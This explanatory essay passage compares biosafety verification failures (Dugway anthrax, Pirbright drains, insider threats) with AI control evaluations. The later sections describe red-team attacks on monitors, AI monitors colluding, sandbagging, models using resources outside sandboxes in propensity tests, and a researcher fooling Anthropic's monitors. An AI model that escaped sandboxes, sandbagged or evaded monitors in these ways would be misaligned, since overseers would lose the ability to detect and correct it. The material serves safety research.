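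The kill rate may not stay the same. If ten of the million spores sit inside a clump that doubles their D-value to three minutes, their numbers fall by only six logs in 18 minutes. The chance of a survivor is then about one in 100,000, ten times the target, and testing a single strip would almost never detect the difference.

Even a well-characterised surrogate gives a misleading result if the test is less demanding than normal use. The Federal Select Agent Program warns that frozen carcasses need a longer cycle than thawed ones. Liquid-waste systems may have to handle large amounts of animal bedding and faeces, so the program advises validating them under real working conditions. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a review of the evidence behind laboratory practices, calls for revalidation after any change that could make a method less effective, such as a larger volume of waste or new equipment.

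The remaining premise, that the hazard does not change because it is tested, looks safest for microbes, since a spore cannot deliberately appear dead. A live spore can still be mistaken for a dead one, though, because heat or radiation may injure a spore without killing it, and an injured spore can take longer to start growing. A technician who stops checking for growth too soon will miss it.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

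For more than a decade, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied other laboratories with anthrax spores that were supposed to be dead. Killed spores keep their outer structure, which makes them useful for developing detectors and diagnostic tests. Dugway killed its spores with gamma radiation and then tried to grow a sample from each batch to check that none had survived. On 22 May 2015, a private company reported that spores from Dugway were alive. The company had decided to check its sample before using it, according to the Defense Department's testimony to Congress, *Opening Statement* (Hassell, 2015).

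According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway prepared 86 batches between 2004 and 2015 and issued a "death certificate" for each. Only 33 were still in stock when the problem came to light. Dugway retested them using a new CDC protocol and found live spores in 17.

The Defense Department's review, published in July 2015, found fault with both how its laboratories killed anthrax spores and how they checked that the spores were dead. The laboratories relied on kill curves, which are graphs of how many spores survive each dose of radiation. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* quotes the review's finding that these curves often did not validate the conditions the laboratories used. Hassell confirmed in the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016),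 that all four of the department's anthrax laboratories had worked outside the validated data.

The number of spores matters because radiation, like steam, kills a fraction of them at a time. For radiation, the D-value is a dose. *Inactivation of RNA Viruses by Gamma Irradiation* gives the example of a million infectious units of a virus with a D-value of 0.25 megarads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Reaching the one-in-a-million target takes 12 tenfold reductions, or 3 megarads. A batch a million times larger would need 4.5 megarads, and after 3 megarads it would still contain one survivor on average. Dugway made much larger quantities than the other three laboratories, whose 63 remaining samples all tested negative even though those laboratories had also worked outside the validated range.

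The review nevertheless considered the failed check the key issue at Dugway. Staff tested only 5% of each batch, the smallest share at any of the four laboratories. If a batch contained ten live spores, evenly mixed, a 5% sample would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing them all. A 10% sample would still have about a 35% chance. Staff also began the check very soon after irradiation, and the review cited evidence that injured spores germinate late.

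A CDC official told the House committee that spores had grown after irradiation in multiple production runs, and that Dugway had routinely sent the material back for more radiation. He said Dugway should have recognised from this that its margin of safety was too small. The chief counsel to the health department's inspector general described another warning, a 2007 shipment of live anthrax for which Dugway had ignored a positive result from its own check.

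By the time of the review, investigators had traced live spores to 86 laboratories that received them directly from Dugway. Some of these laboratories had passed samples on to others, and the Army's final count in December was 194 laboratories. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 575 shipments. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, although 31 people began preventive treatment.

All four premises were in doubt at Dugway. The kill-curve experiments used spores as surrogates for the production batches, but strains of anthrax differ in their resistance to radiation. Dugway also extended the curves to quantities and conditions that the experiments had not covered. The Army's investigators raised the possibility that some spores had repaired their damage after the check, because retests found live spores in batches irradiated up to ten years earlier. They could not tell whether CDC's newer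 protocol would have detected those spores at the time of the check.

Factors other than bad science may also have contributed. According to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015), the July review concluded that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly. The Army's investigators later found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the records used to certify that spores were dead. They also noted that contamination could have introduced live spores after irradiation. They did not find enough evidence to identify a single cause.

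They concluded that the only way to guarantee a batch contained no live spores was to test all of it, which would leave nothing to ship. Cote, Buhr and colleagues (2018) worked on the killing step in *A Standard Method To Inactivate Bacillus anthracis Spores to Sterility via Gamma Irradiation*, comparing dose curves from two Defense Department institutions. *Avirulent Bacillus anthracis Strain with Molecular Assay Targets as Surrogate for Irradiation-Inactivated Virulent Spores* instead replaces the dangerous strain in the product with a harmless one, so that a surviving spore would matter far less.

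### Looking for a surrogate for an AI agent

Filter tests work because particle size is a single scale with a known worst point. Spores can likewise be ranked by how long they take to die under a given treatment. No such scale is known for the strategies an AI agent might use to leave a sandbox. How hard a strategy is to stop depends on the particular sandbox, and a small change to its settings can reverse the ranking.

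A more capable model is the most obvious surrogate, because if a strong model cannot get out, a weaker one probably cannot either. But a model that is better at most tasks may still miss an opening that another model finds. Developers also most need a surrogate when they test their most capable model, and they may then have nothing stronger to use, whereas microbiologists can buy spores that are harder to kill than the pathogen in the laboratory.

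Extra time, extra attempts and full knowledge of the safeguards can only help a red team, whatever its strategy. Shah and colleagues recommend giving red teams that knowledge. Evaluators can therefore set all three conditions at their harshest, as testers do with the airflow through a filter. This makes the test stricter without identifying the strategy that is hardest to stop.

A few barriers work whatever strategy the model chooses. A computer with no network hardware blocks every plan that depends on sending data over a network, so evaluators don't need to find the cleverest one. For connections that an agent needs, evaluators use a red team as a stand-in for the model, and they have to argue separately that the red team is at least as hard to stop.

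## What laboratory certification does not test

A laboratory can pass every airflow and filter test and still have a serious failure. The pathogen may leave by a route that nobody tests, or the laboratory may replace a tested system with one that works less well. Staff make mistakes, and occasionally someone with legitimate access means to do harm. A broader set of tests would detect some of these failures, but others have little to do with the building.

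### The drains at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, on a beef farm in Surrey, southern England. The infected cattle had been in a field about 4.5 kilometres from the Pirbright laboratory site, the only site in the UK permitted to handle the live virus. Experts did not believe the strain was circulating in nature, but laboratories at Pirbright had been using it in July. The outbreak reached eight farms and other premises, according to the UK Government.

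Two organisations did most of the work with this strain. The Institute for Animal Health used small amounts for research, while Merial, a vaccine maker, had just grown two 6,000-litre batches. Both kept their laboratories at low pressure and passed the exhaust air through two HEPA filters, which a contractor tested every year. Investigators had some concerns about how the institute tested its filters but found no fault in the air systems that could explain the outbreak.

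Investigators did find a fault in the drains. Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid, then pumped it through pipes it shared with the institute to a treatment plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus. Defra, the government department that licensed the site, knew that live virus might survive the acid, so it counted the pipes as part of the containment barrier. But Spratt (2007) reported in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that nobody appeared to have inspected them regularly and thoroughly. Some of the pipes were about 50 years old. A survey after the outbreak found misaligned joints, corrosion and tree roots growing through the pipework, which would not have been a major concern in an ordinary drain but was in pipes that had to contain a virus.

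Merial's site director thought that as much as 10% of the virus might stay in the cell debris that the company separated from each batch. Spratt's group calculated that if the acid then destroyed 99.99% of it, about a billion infectious units would still have entered the pipe from the two batches, which implies about ten trillion in the debris before treatment. Even a billion would have been far too many, because a cow has a one in two chance of infection if it inhales 12.5 units. The 99.99% was an assumption, because Merial had never validated the acid on this semi-solid waste, in which organic matter can interfere with disinfectants. The size of Dugway's anthrax batches caused a similar problem to the volume of virus at Merial.

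The virus almost certainly came from Pirbright, and the drains are the best explanation for its escape, but how it reached the farm is less certain. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) describes the most likely sequence. Contaminated water leaked from the drains into the soil, and heavy rain in July may have made this worse. Construction vehicles working near the drains then picked up contaminated soil, and some of them drove past the first infected farm. Spratt's group also considered the drains the most likely source, but noted that no experiment had shown live virus leaving them. The pipes had probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak, so something unusual must have happened that July. Genetic sequencing could not show which laboratory the virus came from, because it differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from the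 institute's at six.

Before the failure, the institute, Merial and Defra had been exchanging letters about replacing the pipes since 2003, but they had not found the money. Defra inspected the institute every year and was satisfied overall in December 2006. At Merial, Defra concentrated on waste while another government body inspected vaccine production, and the two did not share reports. The institute's biological safety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus to enter the shared pipe.

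A parliamentary inquiry later examined the regulator. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* notes that Defra had assigned less than half of one official's time to all the laboratories in the highest category for animal diseases. It quotes Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations for the government, as finding that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked. Defra accepted that regulation could improve but denied that it had caused the release. The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* (2008) reports that Iain Anderson, who reviewed the outbreak for the government, took a second leak in November 2007 as evidence that communication at the site was still inadequate.

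A longer list of tests would probably have caught this problem. If the pipes were part of the barrier, they should have had tests as strict as those for the filters. The 2024 US proposal to write BSL-3 verification into federal regulation also covered systems for decontaminating liquid waste (Federal Register, 2024).

### A replacement system at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) studies Ebola and other dangerous pathogens at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A steam plant on the base sterilised its wastewater until May 2018, when the plant failed after a flood. The institute then switched to treating the water with chemicals. Army Times (2019) reported that the change required new equipment, procedures and working practices in the laboratories. An institute spokeswoman told Research Professional News that the chemical system had "substantially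 increased the complexity" of the work.

A central steam plant heats all the waste piped into it. Chemical treatment depends more on staff, who must use enough disinfectant and leave it long enough to work. So even if the two methods killed pathogens equally well in a validation study, staff would have more chances to make a mistake with the chemical one.

Inspectors knew about the change from the start. Emails released by CDC show that the agency arranged visits for May 2018, September 2018 and March 2019. Before the September visit, a USAMRIID official drafted the agenda and asked the inspectors whether they agreed with it. The plan was to review training slides, attendance sheets, new procedures and validation studies, interview trained staff and tour the BSL-3 laboratories. Before the March inspection, CDC told the institute that it would eventually be able to see the checklists inspectors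 would use.

CDC inspected USAMRIID again in June 2019 and sent it a cease and desist letter on 18 July, according to Military Times (2019). The Federal Select Agent Program suspended the institute's registration, which stopped all its work with listed pathogens. Maryland Matters reported that staff had failed to follow local procedures, some had not had their periodic retraining, and the wastewater system did not meet federal standards. CDC declined to give its reasons publicly, citing national security, but ABC7 later obtained documents in which CDC called some of the violations "serious". According to ClearanceJobs (2019), both CDC and the institute said that nobody had found infectious material outside the laboratories.

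There is therefore no known escape, and the inspection did what it was supposed to do, but it came 13 months after the steam plant failed. The emails do not show whether the problems already existed during the earlier visits. The institute had validation studies for its new procedures by September 2018, but those studies only show that the procedures work when people follow them. To find out whether people follow them on an ordinary day, someone has to watch them work or measure what reaches the drain.

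### How often people are the cause

Reviews often attribute most laboratory accidents to human error. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched a medical database and three biosafety sources and found 94 usable published reports. These described 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died.

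The review attributes 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, 7.4% to needlestick injuries and 7.1% to spills. The source of another 9.1% was unknown. But these figures come mostly from laboratories that work with less dangerous microbes. About 81% of the infections involved pathogens in the second of four risk groups, and only three people caught one from the highest group. One *Salmonella* outbreak, mainly among students and staff in US teaching and clinical laboratories, accounts for 109 of the 309 cases.

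That one type of *Salmonella* has a large effect on the headline figure. It caused 154 infections, and the review attributes 150 of them to procedural error. Excluding all 154, procedural error accounts for about 64 of the remaining 155 infections, or 41%. The category is also broad, covering suspected as well as confirmed breaches of procedure, inadequate training and the wrong choice of protective equipment. Blacksell and colleagues cite an earlier survey of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in which most incidents involved a failure of equipment or infrastructure, although poor practice and inattention were the most likely underlying causes.

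The review lists 16 escapes separately from infections, and 12 of them went beyond the laboratory's outer barrier. It attributes ten to procedural error and one, Pirbright, to engineering, and gives no cause for the other five. The consequences varied widely. A vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually spreads from farm animals. An escape of the SARS virus at a Beijing institute in 2004 led to 11 cases and 747 possible exposures. Several other escapes caused no known illness.

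Human error is often hard to separate from engineering failure. The review classes the Dugway shipments as procedural error, although the procedure itself was at least partly at fault. Pirbright counts as an engineering failure, but the pipes were in poor condition because people had put off replacing them. Whichever label is right, a test of the pipes would have found the damage. Better training might have prevented the accident in Lanzhou but would have made little difference at Pirbright.

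Most of the reports are voluntary, and serious accidents are more likely to reach a journal or a newspaper. Nobody knows how many hours of laboratory work produced the 309 infections, so we cannot calculate a rate. A newer review by some of the same researchers, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. They warn that most causes are unknown or under-reported, which makes the 69.3% look even less reliable.

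Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, studied what makes an accident worse. Of 1,126 incidents, 81 were fatal and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. Failure to kill a pathogen properly, and leaks through wastewater or air, contributed to both outcomes. In the statistical models, incidents at laboratories with higher containment had better outcomes. This is some evidence that the barriers help, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevent, because the data include only laboratories that had an incident.

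The official US record looks much better. In its latest annual report, which covers 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program states that since it began in 2003, work with listed pathogens in registered laboratories has not killed any laboratory workers or caused any reported illness among the public or any outbreak in animals or plants. The program suspended no registrations in 2024.

These statements apply only to the pathogens and laboratories that the program regulates. Blacksell and colleagues count two fatal plague infections in US laboratories, and the plague bacterium is on the federal list. But a Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009 had been working with a weakened strain that the rules exempt, which would explain at least one of the two. The program also counts a worker's exposure to a pathogen inside the laboratory as a "release", so its count of releases can include incidents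 in which nothing left the room.

### People with legitimate access

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at USAMRIID, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court heard the case.

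The FBI's case relied partly on unusual genetic variants shared by spores from the letters and spores in a flask that Ivins looked after. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a review of this evidence. It found the genetic results consistent with a link to the flask, but considered the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or give an opinion on whether Ivins was guilty. The investigation officially concluded that Ivins was responsible, and the laboratory evidence supports that conclusion but does not prove it.

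If the FBI is right about Ivins, someone authorized to be in the laboratory took the spores out, and the fans and filters could have worked perfectly. Even if the FBI is wrong about him, the culprit could still have been an insider, because other people also had access to spores from that flask.

More recently, in April 2025, NIH stopped all research at another Fort Detrick laboratory, its Integrated Research Facility. NIH said publicly that personnel issues among contract staff had compromised the facility's safety culture. Fox News, citing a health department official, reported that one worker had poked a hole in another's protective equipment after a personal dispute. The shutdown and the official explanation are well established, but the tampering is a reported allegation that NIH's statement did not mention.

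If the allegation is true, an ordinary equipment check, such as the suit inspections that Canada requires, could have found the damage, since it detects holes equally well whether they come from wear or sabotage. Periodic inspections have a reasonable chance of catching wear in time because it develops gradually. But someone who wants to hurt a colleague can make a hole the day after an inspection, so only a check just before use would offer much protection against sabotage.

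Spratt's group also looked into sabotage at Pirbright and found no sign of it. The Health and Safety Executive found no evidence that staff had maliciously breached biosecurity. Still, Spratt's group concluded that a determined employee could have removed a small amount of virus, and that this would be hard to prevent at any comparable laboratory. About 120 people had access to the area where the institute worked with the virus. The institute checked new staff's references and, where needed, their visas and work permits, but did no other background checks.

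### Whether anyone tests security by attacking it

Laboratory certification was never meant to cover the intent of the people working in the lab, so a theft does not mean that an airflow test failed. US regulations rely on personnel checks, access controls, inventories and drills to guard against workers who intend harm. But someone still has to find out whether these security measures work.

Everyone who wants access to a listed pathogen in the United States must first pass an FBI security risk assessment, which the Federal Select Agent Program describes as "an electronic records check". This can reveal a criminal conviction or another legal bar, but not a grudge that was never recorded. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The program barred 18 people that year. The most common reason, in seven cases, was being in the country unlawfully.

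The rules are stricter for Tier 1 pathogens, which the program considers the most dangerous if misused. Institutions that hold them must assess a person's suitability before granting access and monitor that person afterwards. They must also give staff a way to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. These rules came into force more than ten years after the anthrax letters. They address intent much more directly than a records check does, but they depend on colleagues noticing a change and being willing to report it.

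A count of vials can be correct even though someone has taken a sample, because microbes, unlike plutonium, can multiply to replace what was taken. The Commons committee heard that Britain had a formal requirement to account for missing radioactive material but not for missing pathogens. Some witnesses doubted that laboratories could usefully record quantities of pathogens. Another concern was that clear labels might make dangerous material easier to steal. The head of the Pirbright institute told the committee that no system could give complete protection against malicious behaviour.

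Access controls are easier to test, and in 2008 GAO assessed those around the country's five BSL-4 laboratories. Its investigators visited each site to check for 15 perimeter controls, such as barriers, cameras and guards. Three laboratories had all or nearly all of them, one had four, and one had three. At one of the two weaker sites, the investigators saw a pedestrian walk into the building through an unguarded loading dock. Federal rules required a security plan but no particular perimeter controls, so a laboratory with very few of these controls could still comply.

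GAO's review was also a checklist. The investigators recorded whether a camera or a guard was present, but did not try to get past either. A laboratory with all 15 controls could still have guards who failed to respond to an alarm. The pedestrian was the closest thing to an attack in the review, and that happened by accident. A perimeter also mainly keeps out outsiders and does not stop an employee with a valid pass.

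Spratt's group found a similar weakness at Pirbright by looking round the site. A fence with razor wire and intruder detection enclosed both organisations, but no fence separated them, so anyone who got through one entrance could reach both. Nobody staffed Merial's entrance during the day. The group thought a determined intruder could get onto the site but was very unlikely to reach the high-containment laboratories.

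US rules also require each registered institution to exercise its security plan every year. These drills could be a more demanding test, but here too the institution chooses the scenario. It could ask someone to try to enter with an invalid pass, or it could have managers discuss what they would do. The rules do not require anyone to play an insider and try to defeat the safeguards.

Other industries go further. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear power plants at least once every three years, with a trained team playing the attackers. A biological laboratory could not safely give a red team access to live pathogens, but it could run an exercise with a harmless substitute and an employee who had agreed to play the attacker. This would show whether alarms, records and colleagues revealed the attempt, but not whether any staff were planning a real one.

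## How an AI control evaluation works

Nobody can yet show that an advanced AI model is not scheming. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers cannot rely mainly on evidence that a model has the goals they intended, because researchers have little agreement on how to show this or whether it can be shown. Control evaluations avoid this problem by assuming the model is scheming and testing the safeguards instead. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2023.

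Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(model can scheme) × P(model will scheme | it can) × P(unacceptable outcome | it will scheme)

Suppose a developer estimates the three factors at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0018, or about one in 560. In a control argument, the developer sets the first two factors to 1, so the risk is at most 0.02, or one in 50. This figure is higher, but it doesn't require evidence about the model's goals. Balesni and colleagues warn that real estimates of this kind would very likely be miscalibrated, so the formula is more useful for organising an argument than for calculating the risk.

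The last factor can also be low because the model is too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards. In 2024 developers relied mostly on that argument. In 2025 Shah and colleagues expected it might soon stop working because models were becoming more capable. If that argument no longer holds, the case has to rest on the safeguards.

### The two teams and the judge

Balesni and colleagues describe a process with a blue team, a red team and a judge. The blue team sets up the safeguards and argues that they would stop a model trying to defeat them, while the red team argues that they would not. The judge decides what counts as a serious violation and whether each test is fair.

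Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The blue team puts the agent in a sandbox, adds a monitor and has a person review anything suspicious. The red team lists safety properties that it thinks the agent could violate, such as "the agent never reads customer records". It then proposes a plan of attack and a test for the most important property. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair.

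The judge considers whether this violation would be serious enough to undermine the whole safety case, whether the test would detect it, and whether the attack is fair. If the proposal falls short on any of these points, the red team has to make a new one. Once the judge accepts a proposal, the red team runs the test and the judge looks at the results. If the safeguards did well enough, the red team moves on to its next proposal. Otherwise the blue team has to improve them, and another round begins.

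The company can deploy the agent once the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. The red team can still make new proposals after deployment, and the judge can order a pause if one is serious enough. Federal policy fixes the list of failures for a BSL-4 laboratory before anyone tests the building, whereas in this process the red team writes the list and can add to it after seeing the safeguards. Balesni and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tried their process extensively in practice.

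The red team plays the scheming model, so it needs to control what the agent does. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, the red team either instructs the model to cause harm or fine-tunes it (trains it further on chosen examples) to do so. This replaces the model's aims but keeps most of its abilities. A person can also take the model's place and decide its actions. Either way, the red team attempts a proxy for the real harm. The customer records, for instance, would be a dummy file behind the same protections as the real ones, much as an oil mist takes the place of a virus in a filter test.

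Both teams also need a reason to do their jobs well. A red team whose members own shares in the company may prefer not to delay a profitable release. Balesni and colleagues suggest linking the red team's pay to the flaws it finds, or bringing in outsiders such as a government institute. The blue team might be tempted to fix only the weaknesses the red team has already used. To discourage this, Balesni and colleagues suggest measures such as withholding some details of successful attacks from the blue team and linking its bonuses to the number of serious incidents in later years.

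### What the evaluators measure

Evaluators need to measure how many violations succeed, how many the safeguards catch, how many false alarms they raise on honest work, and how much they reduce the AI's usefulness. Some violations can count as both successful and caught, because a monitor may catch a violation only after it has happened.

In the bug-fixing example, suppose the red team makes 200 attempts to read the dummy records. The evaluators also run 6,000 ordinary tasks, about a week's work, with the agent behaving normally. Without safeguards, the agent completes 4,800 of them. The blue team tries a lenient setting for the monitor, then a strict one.

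| Measure | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Successful attempts that nobody noticed | 12 | 4 |
| Attempts caught, before or after the fact | 148 of 200 (74%) | 178 of 200 (89%) |
| False alarms on ordinary tasks | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 480 of 6,000 (8%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 4,740 | 4,440 |

On the lenient setting, the monitor flagged 18 of the 30 successful attempts, but too late to stop them. Another 40 attempts failed without setting off an alarm, perhaps because the sandbox blocked them. They did no harm, but the company would not have learned that its agent was attacking it.

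The strict setting cuts successful attempts by two thirds but produces eight times as many false alarms. If each alarm takes a reviewer ten minutes, the weekly workload rises from 10 hours to 80, or two full-time jobs. The agent also completes 300 fewer tasks. These drawbacks may be acceptable for an agent that works next to customer records, but not for one that corrects spelling on a public website. A monitor that blocked every action would stop every attack but leave the agent useless, so the attack success rate is of little use without the figures for false alarms and completed tasks.

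The red team has to make new attempts after the setting changes, because replaying the first 200 would test the new monitor against an opponent who had not adapted to it.

If the agent is not scheming, every alarm during ordinary use is false. After months of false alarms, reviewers may stop looking closely. Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks to keep reviewers alert, which would serve the same purpose as a laboratory's annual drills.

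The 15% cannot be used as the p in a containment claim, because the claim also depends on whether and how often the agent tries, and on how well the red team represents the agent.

### Other tests of AI systems

Developers run several other tests that resemble control evaluations, sometimes in the same sandbox. The main difference is where the harmful intent comes from.

| Test | Question | Source of the harmful intent | Safeguards |
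|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Could the model do it if it tried? | None needed; the testers set the task | Usually not what is under test |
| Propensity test | Would the model choose to do it? | The model itself, if at all | Often weakened, to give it an opening |
| Misuse red-team exercise | Could a malicious user get the model to help? | Someone playing the user | In place |
| Penetration test | Could an attacker get through this computer system's defences? | Security testers | In place |
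| Control evaluation | Would the safeguards hold if the model attacked them? | A red team playing the model | In place |

*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the British government body UK AISI, introduces a capability test that measures whether agents can break out of the sandboxes evaluators use. A low score is reassuring only if the model did its best. A scheming model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on good solutions to very similar tasks, which would make it hard for the model to feign inability. Sandbagging can also affect a control evaluation when the red team uses the model to carry out attacks.

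Anthropic's weakened-sandbox scenarios are a propensity test. Mythos 5 used something outside the sandbox 39% of the time, and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time. Help Net Security gives a rate of 21% for Mythos 5.1, the version between them. Anthropic did not assign the models a harmful aim, so the differences mostly reflect how each model tends to act when it has a way out of the sandbox.

Capability can rise while propensity stays about the same. Anthropic also measured how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities each model could rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and a sister model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3%. Opus 5.5 used something outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same share as Mythos 5.2. In a control evaluation, evaluators assume that both models will try to get out, so they would disregard the similar sandbox figures and give great weight to the models' ability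 to find vulnerabilities.

Two weeks after those results, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described how Anthropic builds a test of this kind. Siren gives a model routine computer administration work in a sandbox with a known fault, and places something useful for the job outside the sandbox. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, and that some tasks are impossible without leaving. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave. AI judges removed scenarios that seemed unrealistic or appeared to authorise an exit. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so a model that gets out of the first can't reach real systems.

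The result depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Mythos 5.2 and three other recent models looked outside the sandbox, or tried to reach something there, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Anthropic calls it "misaligned use" only when the model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed. By that definition, the rate for the same models was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 counts any use of files or credentials outside the sandbox, so it is not directly comparable with either range. In a control evaluation, the judge would have to choose among such definitions before the red team started.

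Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but it could not fully explain Mythos 5.2's result. The models often suspected that they were being tested, and Anthropic detected this suspicion in 67% of Sonnet 5.5's scenarios. The company also cautions that the rates do not estimate how often models leave sandboxes in real use.

Siren's results also show why a safeguard can do well in a propensity test and earn no credit in a control evaluation. When Anthropic described the sandbox to the models and gave them six rules, their attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. This is useful with a model that generally follows instructions. A scheming model would ignore the rules whenever it expected to get away with it, and so would a red team playing one. Another safeguard, a filter that checks commands before they run, does not depend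 on the model's cooperation, so a control evaluation could test how well it works against an opponent.

Control evaluations most closely resemble misuse exercises, and Shah and colleagues present them as an extension of those exercises. Anthropic distinguishes user misuse, in which a person directs an agent to do something harmful, from model misbehaviour, in which the agent does something harmful that nobody requested. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests protects against user misuse, but it does not count as a safeguard in a control evaluation, because the evaluators assume that the model is the attacker.

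Penetration testers attack a computer system to find weaknesses that its owner can repair. Anthropic does something similar when it asks pre-release models to escape its virtualization software. A control evaluation may include this kind of attack, but it also covers more of how the defenders respond. A penetration test has found a flaw once the agent gets through the sandbox, but a control evaluation may record a prevented violation if a reviewer then stops the agent before it reaches anything important. The control evaluation also counts false alarms and lost work, which penetration testers usually have no reason to measure.

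### The control argument

The results of a control evaluation are evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Balesni and colleagues set out the assumptions that the argument needs. Together with the test result, they give the following premises:

1. The developer has identified all the unacceptable outcomes that the model could cause in this use.
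2. The violations in the test are good enough proxies for the realistic ways of reaching those outcomes.
3. The AI systems in the test performed close to the limit of their abilities and did not underperform on purpose.
4. The red team is better at defeating the safeguards than the model would be.
5. The red team had good reason to look for the worst flaws, and the blue team had good reason to build safeguards that work against more than the attacks it had seen.
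6. In the test, the rate of successful violations stayed below a limit that the developer had set and justified.
7. The safeguards stay in place and remain as effective as they were in the test, and nobody steals the model or tampers with it.

Therefore, even if the model is scheming, it is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome in this use.

None of the premises concerns the model's goals. The evaluation measures only premise 6 directly, and the developer has to support the others separately. If someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, for example, premise 7 fails and the safeguards no longer apply, however well they worked in the test.

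Shah and colleagues add that when a system uses AI monitors, the argument must allow for collusion, in which a misaligned monitor deliberately fails to report what it detects. A blue team that uses one copy of a model to monitor another should therefore let the red team control both.

### Control evidence in the 2026 risk reports

Anthropic uses this kind of evidence in its August 2026 Risk Report. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, summarises the report's argument. Anthropic names eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or running unnoticed inside the company, and supports its conclusion with eight claims.

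Claim 5 comes closest to a control argument. It covers known forms of misalignment and forms that appear only in particular circumstances. For harms that Anthropic could reverse, the reasoning is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors its agents, that the monitors would probably detect at least one, and that the company would then act in time.

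A control evaluation mainly tests the third step. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), an outside commentary on Anthropic's report, gives figures relevant to the second step. Roughly half of the text Anthropic's agents process reaches the main monitor at some point. An automatic filter then removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

The chance of detection depends heavily on how many attempts the agent is assumed to make. Suppose a monitor covers half of an agent's activity and catches 74% of the attempts it covers, the share caught in the bug-fixing example. The chance of detecting a single attempt is then 37%. With five independent attempts, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. But independence is a strong assumption for an agent that can adapt, and if the harm is irreversible, detection after even one attempt may come too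 late.

Control evaluations are designed for a model that is working against its overseers in general. The nearest equivalent in the August report is severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Claim 3 is that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, and Claim 6 is that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. The report's reassurance depends more on Claim 3, so in the worst case Anthropic relies mostly on evidence about its models' behaviour, which a full control argument would not use.

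The central premise, Claim 1, is that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If so, the lack of observed sabotage is evidence that little has occurred. The premise becomes harder to support as models improve. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of the November safety documents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert abilities than earlier models, but not strong enough to invalidate the argument, and treated Claims 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 as unchanged. The reviewer accepts the conclusion for now but worries that updating an old argument one model at a time could keep it in use after it has stopped being credible.

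Risk reports can also make a test sound broader than it was. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it, to clarify that a red team had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. A good result for one component is still useful, as it is for a single HEPA filter, but it cannot replace a test of the full system.

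METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a broader exercise in early 2026. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and played the part of an AI model trying to get past the company's monitors. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors "with modest effort".

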